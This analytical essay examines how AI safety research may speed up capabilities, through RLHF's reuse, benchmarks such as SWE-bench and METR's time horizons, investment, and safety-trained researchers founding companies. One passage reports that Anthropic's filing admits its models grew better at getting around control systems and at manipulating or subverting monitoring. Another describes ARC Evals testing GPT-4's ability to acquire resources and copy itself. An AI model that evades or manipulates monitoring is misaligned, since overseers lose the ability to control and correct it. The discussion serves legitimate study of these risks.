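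Habryka worried less about the weeks of acceleration than about Microsoft and Google joining the race. He thought they were much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter thought it might make regulation easier, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and because a sudden series of impressive products might make the public want regulation. An estimate in weeks leaves out these effects, which could matter more than the acceleration itself.

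Long after writing the post, Christiano added a footnote with a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top 10. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He partly qualified the original post by writing that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person, and that it would be wrong to write it off as "not that important". But he still believed that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour compared with the methods developers would otherwise have used. He also wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, because in 2018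 people were doing little each week to reduce the risks.

### Investment since 2022

Investment has since grown far beyond $10 billion. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026. The company's spending commitments over the next decade come to nearly $800 billion. That averages nearly $80 billion a year for one company, whereas Habryka's guess for the whole world in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. Some of these agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may spend less, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

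If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of this boom, Habryka's $10 billion was far too low. But the boom's size doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and The Indian Express reports that existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year. These purchases depend on what 2026 models can do, so surprise at a chatbot in 2022 can't explain them. This supports Christiano's general view that fundamentals matter more than single events. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the same boom might still have started some months later without ChatGPT.

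Anthropic's accounts also show that its money came first from investors and then from customers. In the first half of 2025 the company spent $2.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, which was 201 per cent of its revenue, so investors had to cover much of the bill. A year later these costs had risen to almost $9 billion but were only 55 per cent of revenue. The costs include running models for customers as well as developing new ones, so not all of this spending speeds up progress.

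Companies can also hold money for a long time before spending it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The assumption that investment becomes computing power within a year would be badly wrong for this money. The assumption fits Habryka's total better, because he counted a year's spending by large companies as well as the capital that start-ups raised. Even unspent money has an effect, though, because large reserves make it easier for a company to sign contracts for data centres that don't exist yet.

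### Safety as a selling point

The first step in the chain, from a safety technique to a product that sells, is easier to study now that Anthropic, which advertises its safety work, has had to describe its business to investors. It did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune in December 2025 that the company's success followed from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand.

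Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and there are other explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Both explanations could be true if businesses care more about reliability than the public does, but a company could also attract businesses because its models are good at programming or its sales staff are better. The control Amodei describes also overlaps with following instructions well, which Hendrycks counts as a general capability.

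Anthropic gives investors a different explanation of how it gains customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people who experience Claude's "value firsthand" recommend it to their colleagues, and that use then spreads through the organisation. On this account, Claude gains customers because it is useful, although few people would presumably recommend a model that often made things up or ignored instructions.

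Safety appears more often as a condition for staying in business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks. The company warns that even if its own models do no harm, a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, a safety technique that prevents an accident at one company also protects its rivals' revenue and investment.

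Investors have nevertheless tolerated a lot of bad news about safety. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that its models had become better at getting around the systems meant to control them, and that it had documented cases of them manipulating or subverting monitoring. Existing investors still expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times. Several had expected $2 trillion or more in August, but technology shares had since fallen generally, so one can't attribute the difference to the admissions.

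Some safety measures have lost Anthropic business. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* traces the dispute to the department's allegation that Anthropic would not offer its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company warned in its prospectus that these events might cause it material losses of revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The dispute was over a limit on how customers may use the models rather than a result of safety research, but it shows that a reputation for caution can drive a large customer away. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian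 Express. That delay slowed capabilities progress without involving customers.

A dispute over data storage bears more directly on the effects of safety research. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it announced that it would keep users' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days to check for misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers disliked this, and that Anthropic later listed the policy as a risk to its success. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep no such data.

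The storage rule's effect on sales is hard to separate from other factors. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He mentions the storage rule, users' dislike of several of Anthropic's other models, an impressive new model from OpenAI and possibly the season. He expects growth to recover with a better model, so he seems to think that quality mattered more than the rule. Customers' complaints about storage also show that trust has several parts. A bank may want a model that no criminal can misuse, but still refuse to let the developer keep its confidential documents for a month to prevent misuse.

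Anthropic responded by developing a new technical safeguard, which it began to introduce in November. Customers keep the data on their own servers for 30 days, and Anthropic runs occasional automated 15-minute checks for signs of cyberattacks. If a check finds something, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic's staff can't see the data. The system has no direct effect on the model's capabilities, but it could raise revenue by bringing back customers who had stayed away. Much of that revenue would only replace what Anthropic lost because of its earlier safeguard, however, so the two safeguards together might add little to what the company can spend on its next model.

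## Tools, benchmarks and ideas that capabilities researchers reuse

Safety research can also speed up AI progress when capabilities researchers reuse its software, tests and ideas. Such reuse is easier to trace than investment, since programmers publish their code and scientists cite the papers they draw on, but it is still hard to judge whether others would have produced the same work anyway.

### From RLHF to reasoning models

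Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers adapted this training from RLHF, and several have published enough detail to show which parts they kept.

RLHF's usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and others at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO limits how much a single update can change the model. It also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score an answer will get, and compares the actual score with that prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists robotics, games and control as PPO's typical uses. RLHF combined PPO with a reward model and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

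*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how to turn this into training for mathematics. Its developers kept RLHF's objective and PPO, but replaced the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. By 2025 this had become the standard method in practice for mathematics and code, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says the method is appealing because the program takes almost no compute to run, always gives the same answer the same score, and is harder to exploit than a reward model. Developers still need reward models for open-ended requests, where a program can't check the answer.

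*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called GRPO, which does without the critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group. If answer i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer out of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The critic is typically as large as the model, so removing it saves a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with both bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising its benchmark scores.

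*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) simplified the training in a different way, using ordinary PPO with a rule-based reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its model did better than a comparable DeepSeek model on three mathematics and science tests, after a tenth as many training steps.

| Component | PPO for games and robots | RLHF | GRPO | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
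| Limit on the size of each update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward model trained on human choices | No | Yes | Optional | No |

The first and last columns are identical, so reasoning training can work without either of the components that distinguish RLHF from ordinary PPO. Someone could in principle have taken the algorithm straight from research on games. Work on RLHF helped in a more practical way, because it showed that PPO works on large language models and gave people a reason to write software for it.

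The PPO code in *TRL*, an open-source library by von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020), largely follows the structure of the code for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 project by Geoffrey Irving's safety team at OpenAI.

Another library, verl, began as *HybridFlow* (2024), a system for making RLHF faster. During RLHF the model alternates between writing answers and learning from them, and each step works best with the weights spread across the chips differently. HybridFlow rearranges the weights efficiently between steps and ran 1.5 to 20 times as fast as earlier RLHF systems. Reasoning training involves the same alternation, so the software is easy to reuse for it. For example, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) used verl and checkable rewards to train models with about 7 billion weights, each in under 24 hours on 64 chips.

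HybridFlow was not a safety project, however. ByteDance partly funded it when companies were already using RLHF commercially. It counts as an externality of safety research only if safety researchers deserve the credit for RLHF's popularity.

Without RLHF, the first teams to train reasoning models would have had to write this software themselves. That might have taken a university group months, but a large company would probably have needed less time. Christiano described RLHF as a typical case of not being clever, and just using a big network and optimising for what you care about. Others would probably have thought of an idea that simple, though perhaps not as early as 2017.

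### MMLU and MATH

Benchmarks speed up work on whatever they measure. Suppose an engineer has twenty ideas for improving a model. If she has to judge the results by reading samples, she might test two in a week, but with an automatic test she can try all twenty overnight and keep the best. A shared benchmark also lets her see which rival's method works and copy it, and it gives her managers a number to compete on. If a program grades the answers, she can also train the model on similar problems, using the grade as the reward.

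Dan Hendrycks, who wants safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, led the creation of two of the best-known capability benchmarks. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MATH, from 2021, has problems from mathematics competitions. *Safetywashing*, which he co-wrote, calculates a model's general capabilities from twelve tests, including these two. Developers have tried to raise their models' scores on them. For example, the headline results of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* include scores on 500 problems selected from MATH.

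Neither test measures safety, so one can reasonably say that they were never safety research. The safety argument for such tests is that people can't prepare for what models can do unless someone measures it. Even if that argument is right, the tests are just as useful to developers.

Developers had plenty of alternatives, though, including several tests of common sense, science and school mathematics among the other ten in *Safetywashing*. Among chat models, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, so a developer without MMLU could have ranked most models in a similar order with another test. MATH may have been harder to replace, because a test of common sense is little help to someone trying to improve mathematical reasoning.

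Tests of alignment can become capability targets too. *Safetywashing* examined two that measure how highly people, or language models used in their place, rate a model's answers. Their correlations with general capabilities were 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, about as high as the correlations between capability tests. A company competing for a high score on either is likely to put much of its effort into making its model more capable.

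### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024, has a clearer safety purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness team watches for catastrophic risks, including models that could act on their own. The ability to do software engineering without help was a key part of the team's "medium" risk level for autonomy.

Academic researchers created the original SWE-bench in 2023. It gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, along with the project's code, and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of the tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one, the fix had to produce a warning whose exact wording wasn't in the problem report. The benchmark therefore made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

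OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and rejected any task in which at least one of its three reviewers found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3 per cent of them. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original test to 33.2 per cent on the new one, with no change to the model. According to SWE-bench's news page, OpenAI's Preparedness team also supported new software for running the test, released that June.

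Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the test had become a standard metric in the releases of leading models and that the best score had reached 80.9 per cent. Developers were thus using scores on a test meant to detect dangerous autonomy to advertise their models' progress.

The Preparedness team is only partly responsible for this, because the original SWE-bench was already one of the most popular tests of its kind. The team made the test more precise. Suppose an improvement raises a model's success rate on solvable tasks from 40 to 44 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible, the score rises by only 2.8 points, and a developer needs about 1.7 times as many tasks to distinguish the improvement from luck. Removing impossible tasks saved developers that extra work and kept them from trying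 to improve on tasks that no model could solve. Someone else might well have done this, since many companies wanted a good programming test.

The test also became a less reliable measure of programming skill as scores rose. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that its models often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). If all 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent. Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the tasks come from public code. Each of the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A benchmark speeds up progress only while a higher score requires more skill, and memorising fixes can raise a model's score without making it better at programming.

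### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has produced probably the most influential measurement in AI safety, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's graph from March 2025 showed time horizons doubling about every seven months.

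The graph became popular outside safety research. Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR*, which summarises a New York Times article, calls it an industry-wide obsession and says Wall Street investors use it to follow AI. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's figures and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks.

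One critic, who had written a task for METR's tests, thinks the graph probably increases existential risk. He argues it is more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public, who can already see what AI does by using it. He compares it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chip companies treated that trend as a schedule and invested enough to keep up with it, which helped the trend continue. On this view, the graph could speed up AI development even if no company trained a model to do well on METR's tasks.

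A METR researcher, speaking only for himself, agreed that it is hard to publicise such a measurement without creating some hype, but thought the benefits were much greater. In his view, AI companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself and were openly working towards it, while the public didn't know this. If the main effect were to encourage investment in self-improving AI, he would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, and to publish plans to reach a 16-hour horizon by a certain date, but he had seen no sign of this. METR had also tried to avoid encouraging a race, for example by not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the graph by company. Someone at a leading AI company added that the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR.

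The timing of the graph offers a rough test. It can't have caused the trend up to March 2025, because nobody had seen it. According to METR (2026), time horizons then grew about sixfold in the next nine months, doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven. This would fit with the graph having led companies to work faster, but companies were also expanding reinforcement learning on checkable problems in those months, which is a simpler explanation. In the same note, a main contributor to the original paper also warns that people overstate the precision of the measurements.

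*How to game the METR plot* attributes some of the imprecision to a shortage of tasks. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, so solving one more would raise the success rate there by 7 percentage points. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. This would make the measurement less reliable, but it could still speed up AI progress, because practice on similar problems, unlike memorising a fix, can teach real skills.

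### AutoGPT and the GPT-4 system card

METR, when it was still called ARC Evals, may have accidentally given programmers the idea of running a language model in a loop. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks. The card described how ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. To test this fairly, ARC Evals had put the model in a loop in which it could reason in steps, run code and pass tasks to copies of itself.

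About two weeks later a programmer released AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 in a similar loop to pursue whatever goal the user set. It was one of the first popular AI agents. A participant in an online discussion suggested that AutoGPT's creators had read the system card and taken inspiration from it. He guessed this had made no more than a few weeks' difference, because many others were already building similar things, including the makers of LangChain, a library for connecting language models to tools.

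The evidence for this story is thin. The dates fit, but they would also fit if GPT-4 had been the first model good enough to make the loop worthwhile. Even if the story is true, people probably got one kind of program no more than a few weeks sooner. AI as a whole would have sped up by less than that, unless later agents depended on AutoGPT.

### Induction heads and H3

The best-documented case of an idea passing from safety research to capabilities research began with *induction heads*, which interpretability researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Professor Zarkov" once, an induction head helps the model write "Zarkov" the next time it reaches "Professor". The team argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's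 ability to learn from its prompt.

Transformers use *attention*, which compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text requires about four times as much computation. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In 2022, state-space models were clearly worse than transformers at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

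The experiments tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then one of the letters again, and must produce that letter's number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

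| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D (an earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (another) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. It turns the input into three signals, Q, K and V, and combines them as

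Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying the signals number by number. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". The shift part remembers the previous token, so when the model reads "3", the first multiplication lets it through because "a" came just before. The diagonal part stores the 3. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication releases it.

H3 also improved the modelling of real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

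| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 was 3 points better than the best earlier state-space model and nearly matched the transformer. But with two attention layers added to each model, H3's advantage over the earlier design shrank to 0.2 points. Attention layers already supply the abilities that H3 was designed to add. The paper's largest models, with up to 2.7 billion weights, were hybrids of this kind. They mostly beat transformers of the same size, but insights from research on induction heads may account for little of that success.

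The paper also had sources other than Anthropic's discovery. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to earlier work, and they took the multiplications from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less computation. Without the research on induction heads, they would still have had the recall task. But that task alone would have revealed less, because the older models got about 80 per cent on it and failed the induction-head task badly.

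*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which presents a successor to H3, uses tests inspired by interpretability research. *Zoology* (2023), which studies recall in efficient language models, cites both H3 and the paper on induction heads. *Mamba* (2023) compares its design with H3 and Hyena on the induction-head task, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) makes the task harder by replacing the single marker with a sequence of tokens.

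Designers kept using the test after they had moved on from the H3 layer. A survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), describes H3 as the first model to close most of the gap between state-space layers and attention in language modelling. But it finds that the main remaining weakness of such models was that they applied the same fixed rule to every token, which H3 also did and Mamba does not. The survey also traces later software for running these models quickly to FlashConv, a program from the H3 paper that had nothing to do with interpretability. Someone who only counted citations would credit induction heads with all of this. Tri Dao, who helped lead the work on H3, is also one of Mamba's two authors, and he might have arrived at Mamba another way.

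### Whether interpretability has improved leading models

A few weeks after H3 appeared, Hendrycks told Christiano that he could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. A commenter replied with a link to the H3 paper, but H3 was not a counterexample because it was a promising small model rather than a leading one.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list of gains. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions, and this helped them find a classifier that set a new record on ImageNet. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3 and later BASED. Studies of how transformers represent word position led to methods that help today's models handle very long texts, and studies of attention led to many other basic improvements.

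If Potts is right about Zeiler and Fergus, Hendrycks's statement was already false in 2013 for interpretability in general. But Potts uses the term broadly enough to include informal analysis by engineers who just wanted a better model. None of his examples is a leading language model that became more accurate because of interpretability work done for safety. Hendrycks's statement still seems to hold in 2026 in that narrower sense, which matters more for judging safety research. It has become harder to check because the leading companies no longer publish the designs of their best models. Interpretability has also started to affect models in other ways, such as by helping developers remove dangerous knowledge from training data.

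The lack of capability gains from interpretability isn't entirely reassuring. Potts thinks interpretability has not come close to making AI safe either, and many researchers attribute both failures to the field not yet understanding networks well enough. If researchers could use a method that explained a network well enough to align it to improve the network too, interpretability's capability externalities would grow along with its safety benefits.

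### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023, the H3 paper prompted safety researchers to debate whether to publish interpretability work. Those in favour pointed out that alignment probably needs many people who can build on each other's results, and that publication brings criticism, recruits and academic respect. Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a published result adds proportionally much more to interpretability. Most capability advances had also come from trial and error and a few broad insights rather than from a detailed understanding of networks.

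Those against replied that most people who read a machine-learning paper care more about capabilities than about alignment, and that nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public. They said interpretability could help capabilities researchers in three ways: by directly revealing a better design, by suggesting an idea that leads to one, as with H3, or by letting engineers find faults in a model faster. A few papers are likely to cause most of the harm and most of the good, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has little evidence about what a major one would do.

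Some researchers proposed a compromise: show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publish the rest freely. Under this approach, a new theory of how networks store information would call for more caution than a detector for one concept or another example of a known mechanism. But this requires authors to predict how others will use their work, which is difficult. The researchers who described induction heads were trying to explain how transformers learn from a prompt, and could hardly have known that others would use their finding to test competing architectures.

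Secrecy also does more harm if progress depends on tools rather than single insights. Software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults, which can't happen if only a trusted few have access. One participant said he would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let anyone look inside a model fairly easily.

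## Researchers trained in safety who go on to build AI

Safety research also trains people, and some of them later build more capable AI. Some take jobs in capabilities research. Others do safety work inside an AI company and end up helping it make better models. A few start their own AI companies, which can have a far larger effect than the other two paths because a successful company employs thousands of people and raises billions of dollars.

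### What people gain from a safety programme

Safety programmes look for skills that capabilities research also needs. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. On its track for experimental research, MATS scored applicants mostly on research skills (50 per cent) and technical ability (35 per cent). Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering and 30 per cent for software engineering, so engineering made up 28 per cent of the total score. A company that wants to train larger models would be interested in many of the same applicants, some of whom could have got a job training such models without the programme.

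Fellows gain credentials and contacts as well as skills. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. All of these help with almost any AI job application. Some of the most useful mentors work on safety at leading AI companies, so a fellow may also finish the programme knowing people there.

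Programmes also persuade people that very capable AI may arrive soon. This is a reason to work on safety, but an ambitious person might take it as a reason to build the technology. One online commenter, who offers no data, thinks safety researchers have done so much to speed up AI because many people, once they believe AGI is possible, want to make it and don't think through the consequences.

*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post from around the time of GPT-2, also reports a more ordinary motive: new safety researchers might do capabilities work to build their careers. According to the post, the best excuse for this is that someone else would probably do the same work within six months. The author had passed up ambitious capabilities projects because he worried about advancing capabilities, and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards.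 But he also suspected that researchers accepted this argument partly because it let them carry on as before, and he knew of nobody who had studied the question thoroughly.

A programme can also draw people away from building AI. One MATS alumnus thought he would have become a better engineer if he had stayed in his machine learning job.

### How many alumni work on capabilities

The clearest count comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (preventing harm from AI systems that may not be aligned), and 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4 per cent, worked on AI capabilities.

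Alumni chose these categories themselves, and the right choice wasn't always obvious. MATS heard from two more capabilities workers too late to include them in the statistics, but it published the job descriptions of all three. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment. The third was involved with "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work. The category is so small that adding or removing one person changes the percentage a lot. Including the two late replies would raise it to 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers this misleading because it left out other late replies too. An earlier version of the report gave 7 per cent because it mistakenly counted two people who had not finished the programme in time.

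The alumni who did not reply could change the share even more. The response rate of 46 per cent implies that there were about 85 of them, and those who left safety for capabilities jobs may be less keen to fill in a safety programme's survey. If a tenth of them worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6 per cent, and if a quarter did, about 14 per cent. Some alumni will also have changed jobs since 2024. MATS said it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, which would solve the problem of missing replies.

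The 2025 survey is larger, with 123 respondents, but less informative about capabilities work. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer. A breakdown of 106 respondents places about 95 per cent at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a "frontier lab" (a company that develops the most advanced models), so at least three quarters must have been counted in both categories. The commentary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more, so these categories don't reliably show how many alumni build AI for a living.

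Other surveys have a similar gap. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a survey by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, of several hundred people in AI safety. More than 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their career choice. Someone who took part in one of these projects and then went to improve models at an AI company would not normally be in such a sample.

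These results do matter for replaceability, though. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a Coefficient Giving staff member, uses the funder's surveys and conversations to argue that past programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. If programmes change careers that much, they deserve more credit for alumni who do useful safety work, and more blame for alumni who work on capabilities but would never have done so otherwise.

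None of the surveys has a comparison group. A regression discontinuity design could provide one by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off. MATS uses such a cut-off, and in 2026 about 600 applicants to the experimental track scored highly enough to reach the final stage. But MATS made only about 120 offers in total, so most of those 600 were rejected, and those just above the cut-off probably got very few places. Participation rates would therefore barely differ between the two groups. Mentors' own rankings would give a sharper cut-off, but each mentor ranks only a small number of people.

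### Safety staff inside AI companies

In the 2024 survey, people on safety teams at AI companies generally counted themselves as working on alignment. That describes their jobs fairly but leaves out any help they give the rest of the company. If ten safety researchers each spend a fifth of their time improving the company's shared training software, the company gains the equivalent of two capabilities engineers, while an alumni survey records ten people in safety. Safety researchers may also help the company recruit, since some engineers would refuse to join a company without a serious safety team.

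Some researchers trained in safety learn things they could later use in capabilities work. One MATS alumnus was about to join an Anthropic team that deliberately creates models with dangerous traits to study them. The alumnus mainly wanted to do useful alignment research, but also hoped to gain engineering experience at a leading company.

The case for such jobs is that someone has to apply safety methods to the most advanced models. Christiano, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in 2021, said he had spent a lot of time at OpenAI largely to get such a team going. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail at alignment by doing the work badly at the crucial time, even if the problem wasn't extremely hard. He thought the best remedy was to have teams that had already practised on the best models, and he called such teams an "unusually unambiguous good thing".

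Someone also asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and explain why. He gave five possible reasons, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that he might crowd out people who would have done better alignment work. The third was that he might give respectability to irresponsible projects. The last was that alignment techniques might significantly hasten dangerous AI, either because developers need them to build anything powerful or because developers expect to profit from them.

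### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic after a dispute with OpenAI's leaders. The founders said they wanted to put safety first. Much of the safety community supported them: prominent members encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy sympathisers invested.

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, so they did not need safety research to learn how to build large models. Their concern about safety gave them a reason to leave OpenAI and helped them attract money and staff. They chose to train their own advanced models, though they could have set up an institute that only studied other people's. Defenders of that choice think it is safer for companies that take the risks seriously to lead. Critics complain that Anthropic has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling its models, including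 to the military.

Christiano left OpenAI at around the same time to do more theoretical work on alignment, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He said the timing was not a complete coincidence, since many of the people he talked to at OpenAI were leaving, which made staying less useful. Amodei and Christiano had worked together on RLHF and shared many concerns about AI, so a safety background alone can't explain why Amodei started an AI company.

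Anthropic's own progress also overstates what its founding added, because its staff and money would otherwise have been used elsewhere. Suppose the company is responsible for 20 per cent of progress at the frontier, but three quarters of its people, capital and chips would have gone to its rivals. Its founding then adds 5 per cent of frontier progress. If there is an even chance that the founders would have started a similar company without any concern for safety, the expected contribution of that concern is 2.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out how rivals respond. Competition from Anthropic could push OpenAI and Google to move faster, which might make the total much larger.

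Anthropic's founders meant to build advanced AI, so its models are hardly a side effect of safety research. The term better fits the competitive help the company got from any donors or engineers who supported it only to make AI safer. Investors attracted by its reputation for safety also helped it compete.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Mechanize is a more recent example, but its founders disagreed with the safety community about the risks. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced the company, which makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. In a simulated office, for instance, an AI agent can practise a long task repeatedly while a program checks its work. The company's stated aim is to automate the whole economy as soon as possible.

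All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reports that Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, that Barnett had already left, and that the other two planned to stay for another month or so. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

Barnett replied in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that this was hardly an appropriate response to a measured academic disagreement. He complained that many people in effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much of AI safety, now treated slowing down AI as central to their identity, although the case for it rested on uncertain and questionable assumptions. The founders later answered their critics at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that people were telling them their work would destroy the world, but that the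 safety community had no standard argument or single text they could respond to.

Safety research had little to do with this. Epoch measured how fast AI was improving and tried to predict what would follow, which is useful to people who want to slow AI down or speed it up. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks. He had since become more sceptical of those risks and on balance favoured faster development, though he stressed that his staff held varied views. The founders of Mechanize had also expressed doubts about the usual safety arguments for some time. They chose to speed up AI because they thought it would do enormous good.

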